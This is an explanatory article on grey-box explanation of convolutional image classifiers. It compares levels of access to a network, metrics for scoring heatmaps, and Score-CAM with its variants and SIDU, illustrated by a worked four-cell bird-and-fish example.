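# Explaining convolutional image classifiers from one layer's activations and the output probabilities

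## Levels of access to a convolutional image classifier

A convolutional image classifier is a neural network that takes an image and assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list, such as "tumour" and "no tumour". Its main operation, convolution, applies the same small pattern of weights at every position in the image. Networks of this kind dominated computer vision for about a decade and remain common, though transformers, a newer design, have replaced them in some uses. A classifier can have millions of weights, which training sets automatically from labelled examples, so it gives its answers without reasons that a person could check.

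Explanation methods try to give a reason for a classifier's output after it has been computed. Many of them produce a heatmap, a grid of importance values that software enlarges to the size of the image and lays over it. The best-known kind is the class activation map (CAM), a weighted sum of the grids of numbers inside one layer of the network. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 papers on CAMs and found that most differ in how they estimate the weights, where in the network they take the grids from, and how they evaluate the result.

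Methods for estimating those weights vary greatly in how much information they need. Grad-CAM computes derivatives through the network, while *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) builds heatmaps from only the outputs for randomly masked copies of an image. Other methods fall between these two, using one layer's activations and the output probabilities but not the network's weights, derivatives or training data. According to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020), explainers that only query a model apply to more models, but they may pick up correlations between inputs and predictions that do not reflect how the model works inside. Faithfulness is the usual term for how far an explanation reflects what the classifier actually uses.

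### From pixels to probabilities

A computer stores a colour image as a stack of number grids, one for each colour plane, usually red, green and blue. A convolutional layer places a small grid of weights, the kernel, over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. It then moves the kernel along and repeats. For example, if a row of pixels has brightness 0, 0, 5, 5 and the kernel has weights −1 and +1, the three possible positions give 0, 5 and 0. The result is large only where dark meets bright, so this kernel detects an edge. Real kernels are usually square and cover all the planes, so a 5 by 5 kernel over three planes has 75 weights. The layer typically adds a constant to each sum and then sets negative results to zero, a step called ReLU (rectified linear unit).

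Each kernel produces one grid of results, called an activation map. The kernel and its map make up one channel of the layer, and a layer often has hundreds of channels. The next layer takes these maps as its input, so deeper channels respond to combinations of simpler patterns, progressing from edges to textures and then perhaps to something like an eye or a wheel. Pooling steps shrink the maps by averaging neighbouring values or keeping the largest. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives typical map sizes for an image of 224 by 224 pixels as 56 by 56 in a shallow layer and 14 by 14 or 7 by 7 in the deepest ones. A heatmap from a deep layer therefore looks like a soft blob when stretched to the size of the image.

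The end of the network reduces the deep maps to one number per class, the logit, which can take any value, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. With z_c for the logit of class c and K classes,

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)).

The exponentials make every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

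Someone who can look inside the network at only one layer can treat it as two parts split at that layer. The first part, h, takes the image x and produces the layer's activation maps, A = h(x). The second part, the tail g, takes those maps and produces the output probabilities, p = g(A). The split can be at any layer, but Domeniconi and colleagues note that CAM methods usually use the last convolutional layer before the classification stage, because its maps line up most closely with the classes.

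### A bird, a fish and four cells

A network small enough to work out by hand has all of these parts. Its images have four cells, always in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right, and two colour planes. One image shows a bird's beak in the top left cell and water in the two bottom cells. Its first plane is (4, 0, 0, 0) and its second is (0, 0, 2, 2). The network has a single convolutional layer with two channels. Each channel's kernel covers just one cell and has weight 1 on one plane and 0 on the other, so the layer simply copies the planes:

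A1 = (4, 0, 0, 0), the "beak" channel

A2 = (0, 0, 2, 2), the "water" channel

The tail averages each map, which gives a1 = 1 and a2 = 1, and forms the logits

z_bird = 2·a1 + 0.5·a2 = 2.5

z_fish = a2 = 1

Softmax turns the logits into p(bird) = 0.818 and p(fish) = 0.182. An all-black image is zero everywhere, so both logits are 0 and each class gets a probability of 0.5. Black is the baseline here, the value that replaces whatever an explainer removes.

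Water has a weight of +0.5 in the bird logit, so more water raises that logit. But it raises the fish logit twice as fast, so p(bird) falls. Painting the two bottom cells black raises p(bird) from 0.818 to 0.881. The water therefore counts for the bird if one is explaining the logit, but against it if one is explaining the probability. Eshghi and colleagues list both as usual targets for a class activation map.

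### What the probabilities reveal about the logits

Divide one class probability by another and the denominator of softmax cancels, leaving exp(z_a) / exp(z_b). Taking the natural logarithm gives

log(p_a / p_b) = z_a − z_b.

The left side is the log-odds of class a against class b. For the bird image, log(0.818 / 0.182) is 1.5, which matches the difference between the logits, 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. Anyone with the full list of probabilities can therefore compute the difference between any two logits without access to the network's internals. For a classifier with a thousand classes, this gives 999 independent differences per image.

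The probabilities don't reveal the logits themselves, because adding the same number to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that number varies from image to image. Suppose a twin of the small network has z_bird = 2·a1 − 0.5·a2 and z_fish = 0. The difference between its logits is 2·a1 − 0.5·a2, the same as in the original, so the two networks give the same probabilities on every image. Yet water raises the bird logit in the original and lowers it in the twin. Someone who sees only the probabilities therefore can't test the claim that water adds to the bird logit, but can test the claim that water lowers the odds of bird against fish.

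In practice, using the identity also requires probabilities with enough decimal places. An interface that rounds to three decimals prints 1.000 for any probability above 0.9995, so log-odds of 8 and 80 look the same. An interface that returns only the five most likely classes hides the differences that involve any other class.

### Seven levels of access

An outsider with the least access sees only the top label, "bird". The label still gives some information about the effect of blacking out part of the image. Blacking out the top left cell lowers p(bird) to 0.378 and changes the label to "fish", while blacking out any other cell leaves the label unchanged. But the label is the same whether p(bird) is 0.818 or 0.501. An outsider needs the output probabilities, meaning the full softmax distribution over the classes, to see that difference.

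Read access to the chosen layer lets a user record its activation maps for any image they submit. For the bird image, the maps would show activity in the top left cell of channel 1 and the bottom cells of channel 2, but not what the tail does with that activity. Real channels have numbers rather than names like "beak" and "water", so somebody has to work out what each one responds to.

With write access, the explainer can also replace the layer's activations with other values and run the tail on them. Writing zeros into A2 gives p(bird) = 0.881. Painting the bottom cells black gives the same result because this layer copies the image, so the small network makes read access look more capable than it usually is. In an ordinary network, painting over part of an image changes many channels at once, and there may be no image that sets one channel to zero and leaves the others unchanged, in which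 case only write access can isolate that channel.

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one activation or one pixel changes by a tiny amount. A single backward pass through the network computes all the gradients for that output. In the example, the log-odds of bird against fish rise by 0.5 for each unit added to a cell of the beak map and fall by 0.125 for each unit added to a cell of the water map. An explainer with write access could estimate the same gradients by changing one value slightly at a time and rerunning the tail. That takes eight reruns here, and about 100,000 for a layer with 512 channels on a 14 by 14 grid. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) similarly notes that some adversarial attacks, which use inputs built to make a system fail, estimate gradients over many queries when fuller access would supply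 them at once.

An explainer with all the weights can compute everything above and can also copy the model. Training data may show why the network learned to compute an answer as it does, but not how it computes it. For example, if nearly every fish photograph had water in it, that would explain the tail's weight on the water channel. Casper and colleagues put training data, documentation and source code in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also keeps it apart from levels that build on one another. The order at the top of the ladder is therefore loose, since a person can have the weights without access to any training images.

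| Level | What it yields for the bird image | Typical holder |
|---|---|---|
| Top label | "bird" | user of a finished app |
| Output probabilities | bird 0.818, fish 0.182 | API user, outside researcher |
| Read access to one layer | A1 = (4, 0, 0, 0), A2 = (0, 0, 2, 2) | engineer with a compiled model; auditor under a special agreement |
| Write access to that layer | p(bird) = 0.881 with A2 set to zero | engineer who can split the compiled model; auditor with a research interface |
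| Gradients | slope of the log-odds: +0.5 per beak cell, −0.125 per water cell | developer; auditor with a research interface |
| All weights | 2 and 0.5 for bird, 0 and 1 for fish, and both kernels | developer; anyone who downloads an open model |
| Training data | the labelled photographs | developer |

### Who holds which level

Most writing on this question concerns audits of AI systems in general, and lately of large language models, but the positions also apply to image classifiers. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) match each type of auditor to a level of access. A company's own teams have full access, regulators have partial or full access, trusted third parties have partial access, and outside researchers, civil society and ordinary users have only inputs and outputs. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*,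 Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) place regulators at the lowest level of access, but they describe a regulator who comes in from outside after an incident, rather than one checking compliance with documents in hand. They also warn that access is patchy in practice, so an investigator may have weights without training data, or logs without the prompts.

Outside auditors seem rarely able to read a layer's activations. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, as far as the public knew, voluntary outside audits of leading systems had involved queries and limited documentation. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) still found outside evaluators often restricted to querying, and *Frontier AI Auditing* describes access to internals as "currently highly limited". Developers have reasons to limit access.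 Log-probabilities alone can expose details of a model's architecture, such as the width of its hidden layers, according to Charnock and colleagues, and Casper and colleagues note that some combinations of weights and activations might let an outsider reconstruct parameters. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that lets auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's servers without being able to copy the model, which they call "de facto white-box" access. An interface that returned one layer's activations would be a much more modest version of this.

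The engineer with a compiled model is probably the more common case. After training, a company converts its network into a file that runs quickly on a phone, a camera or a server. As *ONNXExplainer* (2023) describes, today's software frameworks freeze the trained model at this point and keep only the forward computation, so the converted model can't compute gradients. (ONNX is an open file format for moving networks between frameworks.) The engineer can often mark an intermediate map as an extra output, which gives read access, or cut the file at the chosen layer and run the back half separately, which gives write access. *ONNXExplainer* restores gradients by defining a derivative for each operation in the file, but this takes work and requires a readable file, which a program compiled for one particular chip may not provide. Byun and Lee (2024), in *ReciproCAM*, cite the difficulty of computing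 gradients as one motive for their method, which perturbs the activation maps and observes the output.

The labels "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" mean different things in different sources. Charnock and colleagues count reading activations as grey-box and changing them as white-box. Petsiuk and colleagues call a method white-box if it uses any internal state of the network. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use grey-box for logs, prompts and configuration, and count the analysis of activations as white-box. The sources also differ on output probabilities. Casper and colleagues treat sampling probabilities as grey-box information, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues call their method RISE black-box although it needs class probabilities. A method that reads one layer's activations and the output probabilities is therefore grey-box or white-box depending on whose definition is used.

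### Permission to submit modified images

The ladder leaves out whether the explainer can run the model on new images. Most methods that use probabilities to judge importance assume this, because they submit altered images, with parts blacked out, blurred or dimmed, and get an answer for each. Camburu's definition of a black-box explainer includes the ability to query the model "on any input". An investigator who has only a log of past images and their probabilities cannot do this, however detailed the log.

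The same classifier must answer every query. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a provider can update a model silently, and the explainer would then be comparing the outputs of two different networks. The explainer also needs enough queries, since a single heatmap can take hundreds or thousands and a commercial interface may limit the rate. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least the ability to query the system, in part because the auditor can then try inputs that nobody has tried before. Casper and colleagues do not dispute that queries are useful, but they are wary of explanations based on queries alone, because these techniques can only change the input and observe the output, and the results are often misleading. Whether adding one layer's activations fixes this is an empirical question, and answering it requires a way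 to score heatmaps.

### Scoring a heatmap

Suppose the prediction "bird" has two competing heatmaps, a beak map (1, 0, 0, 0) and a water map (0, 0, 1, 1). We can test each one by multiplying the image by the heatmap, cell by cell, so that only the highlighted part remains. Let y be the class probability for the full image and o the probability for the part that remains.

Average Drop is the percentage of confidence that the class loses, max(0, y − o) / y × 100, averaged over many images, and lower is better. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) credits it to *Grad-CAM++*, by Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017). The formula here follows *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, by Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021). Domeniconi and colleagues print it with o in the denominator, which would change the water map's score from 54 per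 cent to 117, so figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same formula. Increase in Confidence, which Poppi and colleagues call Average Increase, is the percentage of images for which o is greater than y, and higher is better.

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion metrics. Deletion removes pixels from most to least important and records the class probability after each step. The score is the area under the curve of these probabilities, and a low area is good because the probability should drop sharply early on. Insertion adds pixels in the same order, and a high area is good. Petsiuk and colleagues fill deleted pixels with a constant value but start insertion from a blurred copy of the image because, they explain, an oval patch of restored pixels on a plain canvas might be classified as a balloon.

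ADCC, from Poppi and colleagues, merges three quantities, each on a scale from 0 to 1. One is Average Drop. Another is complexity, which they measure by the sum of the heatmap's absolute values and which amounts to the share of the image that the heatmap lights up. The last is coherency: the correlation between the heatmap and a new heatmap that the same method produces from the surviving part of the image, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is their harmonic mean, with the two undesirable quantities turned around:

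ADCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop)).

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game, which needs a human annotation instead of extra queries. A heatmap counts as a hit if its highest point lies on the annotated object, and the score is the share of hits. The score measures whether heatmaps find the object, which is not quite the same as faithfulness, since a classifier may rely on the background.

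The scores for the bird image follow. The baseline is always black, ties between cells are broken in reading order, and coherency is assumed to be 1 for both maps.

| Score | Beak map | Water map |
|---|---|---|
| p(bird) on the surviving part | 0.881 | 0.378 |
| Average Drop (lower is better) | 0% | 54% |
| Increase in Confidence (higher is better) | 100% | 0% |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.463 | 0.723 |
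| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.818 | 0.573 |
| ADCC (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Pointing game, bird annotated at top left | hit | miss |

The beak map does best on every score, as it should, because the beak is the only thing in the image that raises the probability of "bird". The scores seldom agree like this on real images, and a heatmap that explains nothing can easily do well on some of them.

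## Score-CAM: using a layer's activation maps as image masks

Average Drop tests a finished heatmap by keeping only the part of the image it highlights. Score-CAM applies nearly the same test to each activation map of the chosen layer and uses the results to build the heatmap. A map gets a large weight if the class score stays high when the image is masked to show only the areas where that map is bright.

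*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang et al., 2020) introduced the method to replace the gradients that Grad-CAM uses as weights. Gradients can vanish where a network's response is flat, and a large gradient does not guarantee a large effect on the class score. In one of the paper's examples, Grad-CAM gave three activation maps the weights 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. The map with the largest weight covered an animal's head, but keeping only that region of the image raised the class score less than keeping only the region covered by either of the other maps.

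### One mask per channel

The explainer runs the original image X through the network once and records the activation map A_k of every channel k. It enlarges each map to the size of the image, filling in values between neighbouring cells, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1:

H_k = (A_k − min A_k) / (max A_k − min A_k).

The explainer uses H_k as a mask, multiplying the image by it pixel by pixel. This leaves the image unchanged where the map is at its maximum, blacks it out where the map is at its minimum, and dims it in between. A channel that is zero everywhere has no range to rescale, so an implementation has to skip it.

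Next, the whole network runs on each masked image. The weight of channel k is the rise in the score of class c over the score of a baseline image X_b, which Wang and colleagues set to zero:

w_k = f_c(X ∘ H_k) − f_c(X_b).

Here f_c is the class score and ∘ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps, with negative totals set to zero:

L_c = ReLU(w_1·A_1 + w_2·A_2 + …).

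The weighted sum uses the recorded activation maps rather than the masks, so a strongly active channel adds more to the heatmap than a weakly active one with the same weight.

For the bird image, the maps are already the size of the image, so they only need rescaling. This turns A1 into the mask (1, 0, 0, 0) and A2 into (0, 0, 1, 1). These are the same grids as the beak and water heatmaps scored earlier, so the masked images again give p(bird) = 0.881 and 0.378. Subtracting the black baseline's 0.5 gives weights of +0.381 for the beak channel and −0.122 for the water channel. The weighted sum of A1 and A2 is (1.52, 0, −0.24, −0.24), which ReLU reduces to (1.52, 0, 0, 0).

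This heatmap highlights the beak, as it should. But it shows the water the same way as the empty top right cell, although the water counts against "bird" and the empty cell has no effect. Wang and colleagues apply ReLU because they are interested only in features with a positive influence on the class.

### Reading the layer once

Score-CAM edits only the image, so it doesn't need write access to the layer. It needs to read the layer's activations only during the first run, on the original image. Every later run is an ordinary query that returns output probabilities. An engineer with a compiled model could use it without splitting the model file in two. An outside auditor could also use it if the developer supplied one set of activation maps per image. Each query returns probabilities for all classes, so one set of queries is enough to produce a heatmap for every class.

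Wang and colleagues contrast these masks with RISE's random masks. The SIDU method also makes its masks from activations but weights them differently.

However, the masks act on the image, so each weight measures the effect of a region of the image rather than of a channel. Suppose the small network had a third channel with the map (1, 0, 0, 0), which the tail ignores. Its mask would be identical to the beak mask, so it would also get a weight of +0.381. That would do little harm, since it would only brighten a cell that matters anyway. But if a wider kernel made the channel's map (1, 0.5, 0, 0), the heatmap would show 0.19 in the empty top right cell, although neither that cell nor that channel affects the output. An explainer with write access could set the channel to zero, rerun the tail and find that the output doesn't change.

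### Two versions of the weighting rule

The formula for w_k above follows the definition in *Score-CAM*. The step-by-step algorithm in the same paper differs from it in two respects. It takes the class score to be the logit, and it passes the increases through softmax across the channels, which makes all the weights positive and makes them add up to 1:

w_k = exp(S_k) / (exp(S_1) + exp(S_2) + …), where S_k = f_c(X ∘ H_k) − f_c(X_b).

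The code of TorchCAM, an open-source library of CAM methods, also applies softmax to the channel scores.

If the scores are probabilities, softmax turns +0.381 and −0.122 into 0.623 and 0.377. The water channel now has a positive weight, although water lowers the probability of "bird". Softmax ignores any constant added to all its inputs, which is also why an outsider can't recover logits from probabilities. The baseline score is such a constant, so it cancels out, and zero no longer separates evidence for the class from evidence against it. The final ReLU can't restore this distinction when the layer's activations are never negative, because the weights are all positive and there are no negative totals to remove.

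The table gives the result of each combination for both classes, with the cells in the usual order.

| Weighting rule | Weights for "bird" (beak, water) | Heatmap for "bird" | Heatmap for "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in probability | +0.381, −0.122 | (1.52, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.24, 0.24) |
| Rise in logit | +2, +0.5 | (8, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 2, 2) |
| Rise in probability, then softmax | 0.623, 0.377 | (2.49, 0, 0.75, 0.75) | (1.51, 0, 1.25, 1.25) |
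| Rise in logit, then softmax | 0.818, 0.182 | (3.27, 0, 0.36, 0.36) | (1.08, 0, 1.46, 1.46) |

With probabilities and softmax, the water cells in the "bird" heatmap are 30 per cent as bright as the beak. The "fish" heatmap is worse, because its brightest cell is the beak, the strongest evidence against "fish". The beak channel has the larger activations, and the weights differ too little to compensate.

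This problem grows with the number of channels. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so after softmax no weight can be more than e (about 2.7) times another. In a layer with 512 channels, a channel that raises the class probability from 0 to 1 gets a weight of 0.0053, and a channel that doesn't raise it gets 0.0019. The heatmap is then close to a plain average of all the activation maps, which is the same for every class. Logits have the opposite problem. A gap of 10 between two logits makes one weight about 22,000 times the other, so a few channels can determine the whole heatmap.

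Using logits also requires information that an outsider can't get from the output probabilities. The small network's twin gives the same probabilities on every image, but its weights would be 0.924 and 0.076 instead of 0.818 and 0.182, so the two heatmaps would differ. An outsider can use log-odds instead. The log-odds of bird against fish rise by 2 over the baseline for the beak mask and fall by 0.5 for the water mask, so without the softmax across channels the weights have the correct signs.

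Wang and colleagues justify softmax by arguing that the size of the raw score varies unpredictably between passes. In their example image of a dog and a cat, "pre-softmax" weights make the cat heatmap cover both animals, while "post-softmax" weights confine it to the cat. They don't make clear whether this softmax runs over the classes or over the channels. A softmax over the classes would explain the improvement, since it changes the water's weight for "bird" from +0.5 to −0.122. Anyone comparing Score-CAM heatmaps from different programs should therefore check which score each program uses and whether it applies softmax across the channels.

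### Results on ImageNet

Wang and colleagues tested Score-CAM on VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, using photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled dataset with 1,000 classes. For Average Drop and Increase in Confidence, they used 2,000 random images and blanked half the pixels of each. To measure localization, they took 500 images in which the object filled no more than half the picture and computed the share of each heatmap's total value that fell inside a box around the object. Their comparison included Mask, an older method that searches for a small decisive region.

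| Method | Average Drop (lower is better) | Increase in Confidence (higher is better) | Share inside the box (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 63.5% | 5.29% | 56.1% |
| RISE | 47.0% | 14.0% | 36.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 47.8% | 19.6% | 48.1% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.5% | 18.9% | 49.3% |
| Score-CAM | 31.5% | 30.6% | 63.7% |

Score-CAM also had the best deletion area, 0.077 against 0.082 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.089 for Grad-CAM, and the best insertion area, 0.386 against 0.346 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.357 for Grad-CAM. It passed a sanity check because its heatmaps changed when the experimenters randomised the network's weights. The supplement to *Score-CAM* shows example heatmaps rather than scores for other architectures and for images with added noise.

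Score-CAM's large lead on the first two measures is weaker evidence than it looks. The method chooses its weights with nearly the same test that these measures apply to the finished heatmap, so it should do well on them. Wang and colleagues call the measures similar to their weighting rule. On deletion, which removes the highlighted pixels instead, the lead over Grad-CAM++ was only 0.005.

Later papers measured Score-CAM again while testing other methods. One of them, *Reliable or Deceptive?* (Mitra, Sukul and colleagues, 2024), tested it on VGG-19 and ResNet-18 with 2,000 ImageNet images.

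| Measured by | Network | Average Drop: Grad-CAM | Average Drop: Score-CAM | Increase: Grad-CAM | Increase: Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | VGG-16 | 47.8% | 31.5% | 19.6% | 30.6% |
| Poppi and colleagues | VGG-16 | 66.42% | 26.13% | 5.92% | 24.75% |
| Poppi and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 32.99% | 8.61% | 24.27% | 46.00% |
| Mitra and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 9.77% | 8.48% | 28.45% | 31.15% |
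| Mitra and colleagues | VGG-19 | 12.51% | 12.75% | 28.85% | 26.75% |

Score-CAM is far ahead of Grad-CAM in the measurements by Poppi and colleagues, slightly ahead on ResNet-18 and slightly behind on VGG-19. *Towards Better Explanations* (Jung, 2021) reports a split result on ImageNet and two other photo collections. Score-CAM had a lower Average Drop on all three (14.81 per cent against 15.80 on ImageNet), but Grad-CAM had a higher Increase in Confidence on all three (39.0 per cent against 37.2 on ImageNet). XGrad-CAM, another gradient method, beat both on ImageNet. Score-CAM is therefore probably at least as good as Grad-CAM on Average Drop in most settings, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on the network and the details of the test.

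Wang and colleagues also suggest using the method to find out why a classifier made a mistake. In their example, the network classified a photograph labelled "bicycle" as "person". The heatmaps for the two classes highlighted different parts of the picture, and the "person" region was the main distraction. They attribute the error to training photographs in which people usually appear with bicycles. That explanation is plausible, but checking it would require access to the training data.

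### Thousands of passes for one heatmap

Score-CAM needs one full forward pass through the network per channel. The last block of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, so one heatmap takes 2,048 passes, plus one on the original image. Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass. *Cluster-CAM* (Feng, Ji and colleagues, 2023) timed both methods on a consumer graphics card and reported 4.647 seconds for Score-CAM with 256 passes, against 0.078 seconds for Grad-CAM. Score-CAM's passes don't depend on one another, so a machine with enough memory can run many at once. An auditor working through a rate-limited interface can't do this, and explaining 100 images on ResNet-50 would take more than 200,000 queries.

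The simplest way to speed up Score-CAM is to score fewer channels. Some implementations keep only the channels whose maps vary most across the image. According to a review by Eshghi and colleagues, gScoreCAM selects channels by their gradients and cuts Score-CAM's running time about eightfold on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Because gScoreCAM needs gradients, it loses Score-CAM's main advantage for an outsider. The same review lists ReciproCAM as 148 times faster than Score-CAM, but ReciproCAM requires write access to the layer's activations.

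Cluster-CAM saves passes without further access. It uses K-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar items, to sort the activation maps into a few clusters, and then averages the maps within each cluster. Each average serves as one mask, so six clusters need six scored images. Feng and colleagues call the average map with the highest class score the "cognition-base" and the one with the lowest score the "cognition-scissors". They discard the rest and combine the two:

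heatmap = b·base − (1 − b)·scissors,

where b is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. In the bird example, two clusters would simply be the two channels. With b = 0.5 the heatmap is (2, 0, −1, −1), which marks the water as evidence against the bird.

The minus sign is reliable here only because the water lowers p(bird). Cluster-CAM never compares the lowest-scoring map with the baseline, so it subtracts that map even if the map raises the class score above the baseline. The subtraction can, however, reveal evidence against a class. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a photograph of a guenon, an African monkey, the forehead region scored highest and the face region scored only 0.026. They explain that a dark face is typical of langurs, a different group of monkeys, so the face counts against "guenon". Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM both highlighted the face.

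On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the classifier's confidence fell by 11.60 per cent with Cluster-CAM, 12.21 per cent with Score-CAM and 17.94 per cent with Grad-CAM. These figures aren't directly comparable with Average Drop, because Feng and colleagues' formula lets a rise in confidence offset a fall. Cluster-CAM took 0.382 seconds per image, about a twelfth of Score-CAM's time. Its gain in quality over Score-CAM is small and depends on the number of clusters. When Feng and colleagues varied that number from two to eight, the heatmaps changed visibly, and the best setting differed between networks and even between images. A user with no annotated object to check against would have little basis for choosing the number of clusters.

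### Sharper maps

*ScoreCAM++* (2025) keeps Score-CAM's forward passes but changes how the activation maps are scaled. Mitra and colleagues argue that rescaling each map to the range 0 to 1 blurs the difference between important and unimportant areas. They use tanh instead, which leaves small values almost unchanged and flattens large ones towards 1. They apply it twice, once to make the mask and once to the maps in the final sum.

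In Mitra and colleagues' ImageNet tests, Average Drop fell from 12.75 to 7.28 per cent on VGG-19 and from 8.48 to 4.17 per cent on ResNet-18. Increase in Confidence rose from 26.75 to 38.25 per cent on VGG-19 and from 31.15 to 43.75 per cent on ResNet-18. The improvement is large, but its exact size is uncertain because a separate test of the two changes, also on VGG-19 and ImageNet, gave the full method an Average Drop of 4.28 per cent instead of 7.28. In that test, using tanh only for the mask gave 9.76 per cent, so much of the benefit seems to come from applying tanh to the final sum.

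Unlike rescaling from 0 to 1, tanh depends on the absolute size of the activations. A layer with activations around 0.1 gives masks that dim the whole image to about a tenth of its brightness, while one with activations of 3 or more gives nearly binary masks. In the bird example, tanh turns the beak's 4 into 0.999 and the water's 2 into 0.964, which removes most of the difference between them. With probabilities and softmax weights, this raises the water cells from 30 to 59 per cent of the beak's brightness in the final sum.

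A heatmap with a larger bright area also preserves more of the image, which can lower Average Drop without explaining anything better. Mitra and colleagues reply that Augmented Grad-CAM++, a gradient method, highlights larger regions than their method does and still scores worse. They also removed the highlighted regions and measured the fall in the class logit, which was 9.65 for ScoreCAM++ and 7.89 for Score-CAM. But removing a larger region tends to lower the logit more, and Augmented Grad-CAM++ came second on this test with 9.08. Comparing the methods with equal highlighted areas would be a better test.

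Augmented Score-CAM leaves the scaling unchanged. It makes a heatmap for each of several altered copies of the image and merges them into one, as Ibrahim describes in *Effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Visual Explanations in Images*. The alterations, such as shifts and rotations, are of the kind used to enlarge training sets. The layer's coarse grid falls on slightly different parts of the picture each time, so the merged heatmap can show finer detail than any single one. Eshghi and colleagues report that the method improved on Score-CAM in Average Drop, Increase in Confidence, overlap with the object and the preferences of human viewers. The number of masked images grows with the number of copies, so ten copies on the last block of ResNet-50 would need 20,480 masked images. Wang, Naidu and colleagues (2020), in *SS-CAM*, also aim for sharper localization. They add random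 noise and average the results, which also multiplies the number of passes.

### Masked images as unnatural inputs

All these variants get their weights from the network's output on partly darkened images. The network was trained on ordinary photographs, which rarely contain a bright blob fading into black, so its output may reflect the darkness or the blob's shape rather than the loss of what the mask removed. Dimming a feature also need not reduce its effect on the output in proportion. A mask value of 0.25 leaves an eye at a quarter of its brightness, which may be too dim for any channel to respond to, or still bright enough to recognise easily.

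Wang and colleagues chose soft masks because they wanted to keep a region of the image rather than single pixels. A smooth mask also creates weaker false edges than a hard one. For example, an edge-detecting kernel with weights −1 and +1 gives 0 everywhere on a row of four equally bright pixels, 5, 5, 5, 5. A hard mask turns the row into 0, 0, 5, 5 and creates an edge with a response of 5. A mask that fades evenly from 0 to 1 turns it into 0, 1.7, 3.3, 5, and the strongest response is only 1.7, although the false edge now extends over the whole row.

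Comparing the masked images with each other isn't fair either, because the masks remove different amounts of the image. A channel with a broad map can get a large weight just because its mask leaves the image nearly intact. Suppose the bird network had a channel with the map (3, 0, 3, 3). Its mask would blank only the top right cell, which is already empty, so the image would stay the same and p(bird) would remain 0.818. The channel would get a weight of +0.318, almost as much as the beak channel, even if the tail's output didn't depend on it.

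The colour that replaces masked pixels also matters. Wang and colleagues set the baseline to zero "for simplicity", and they acknowledge, when discussing the deletion test, that every way of removing pixels has drawbacks. Their network takes normalised images, which have had the average ImageNet colour subtracted. If the mask is applied after that step, zero is a dull grey. An outsider who masks an ordinary image file before submitting it gets black instead, and may get a different heatmap for the same picture and network.

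Users can measure how much the fill affects heatmaps for their own classifier. They replace X ∘ H_k with X ∘ H_k + B ∘ (1 − H_k), where B is a blurred copy of the image or a plain colour, and use B as the baseline too. If the important regions stay the same for several choices of B, the heatmap probably doesn't depend on the fill. Each additional B requires another full set of passes.

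## SIDU and EBAnO: two other ways to make masks from activations

To explain a class, Score-CAM weights each mask using only that class's probability, although every query returns probabilities for all classes. SIDU (Similarity Difference and Uniqueness) also masks the image with activation maps, but it weights each mask using all the probabilities. Muddamsetty, Jahromi and Moeslund (2020) proposed it in *SIDU* because heatmaps from Grad-CAM and RISE often covered only part of an object, which they considered a serious fault in medical uses. EBAnO (Explaining BlAck-box mOdels) instead uses the activations to group positions in the image where the network responds similarly, then hides one group at a time.

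### How SIDU weights a mask

SIDU takes the activation maps of the last convolutional layer, sets every value above a threshold to 1 and every other value to 0, and enlarges each map to the size of the image. The enlargement blurs the edges, so each finished mask M_i has values between 0 and 1. *Visual Explanation of Black-Box Model* (Muddamsetty, Jahromi and colleagues, 2021) uses a threshold of 0.5 and reports that other thresholds hardly change the heatmap. Thresholding discards the strength of a response, so activations of 0.6 and 60 both become 1.

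The explainer multiplies the image by each mask, runs the network and records the full list of probabilities, P_i. If P is the list for the unmasked image and there are N masks, the two terms are

SD_i = exp(−‖P − P_i‖ / (2σ²))

U_i = ‖P_i − P_1‖ + ‖P_i − P_2‖ + … + ‖P_i − P_N‖.

The double bars stand for the distance between two lists, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. Despite its name, the similarity difference SD_i is highest, at 1, when masking leaves the probabilities unchanged. The uniqueness U_i is large when the probabilities from mask i are far from those from the other masks. The mask's weight is the product of the two, W_i = SD_i · U_i, and the heatmap is the average of W_i · M_i over all the masks.

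The uniqueness term is based on an assumption about human vision, that people notice regions that stand out. Muddamsetty and colleagues expect the term to lower the weight of irrelevant regions. But a mask can also stand out because the region it leaves visible contains evidence for a different class.

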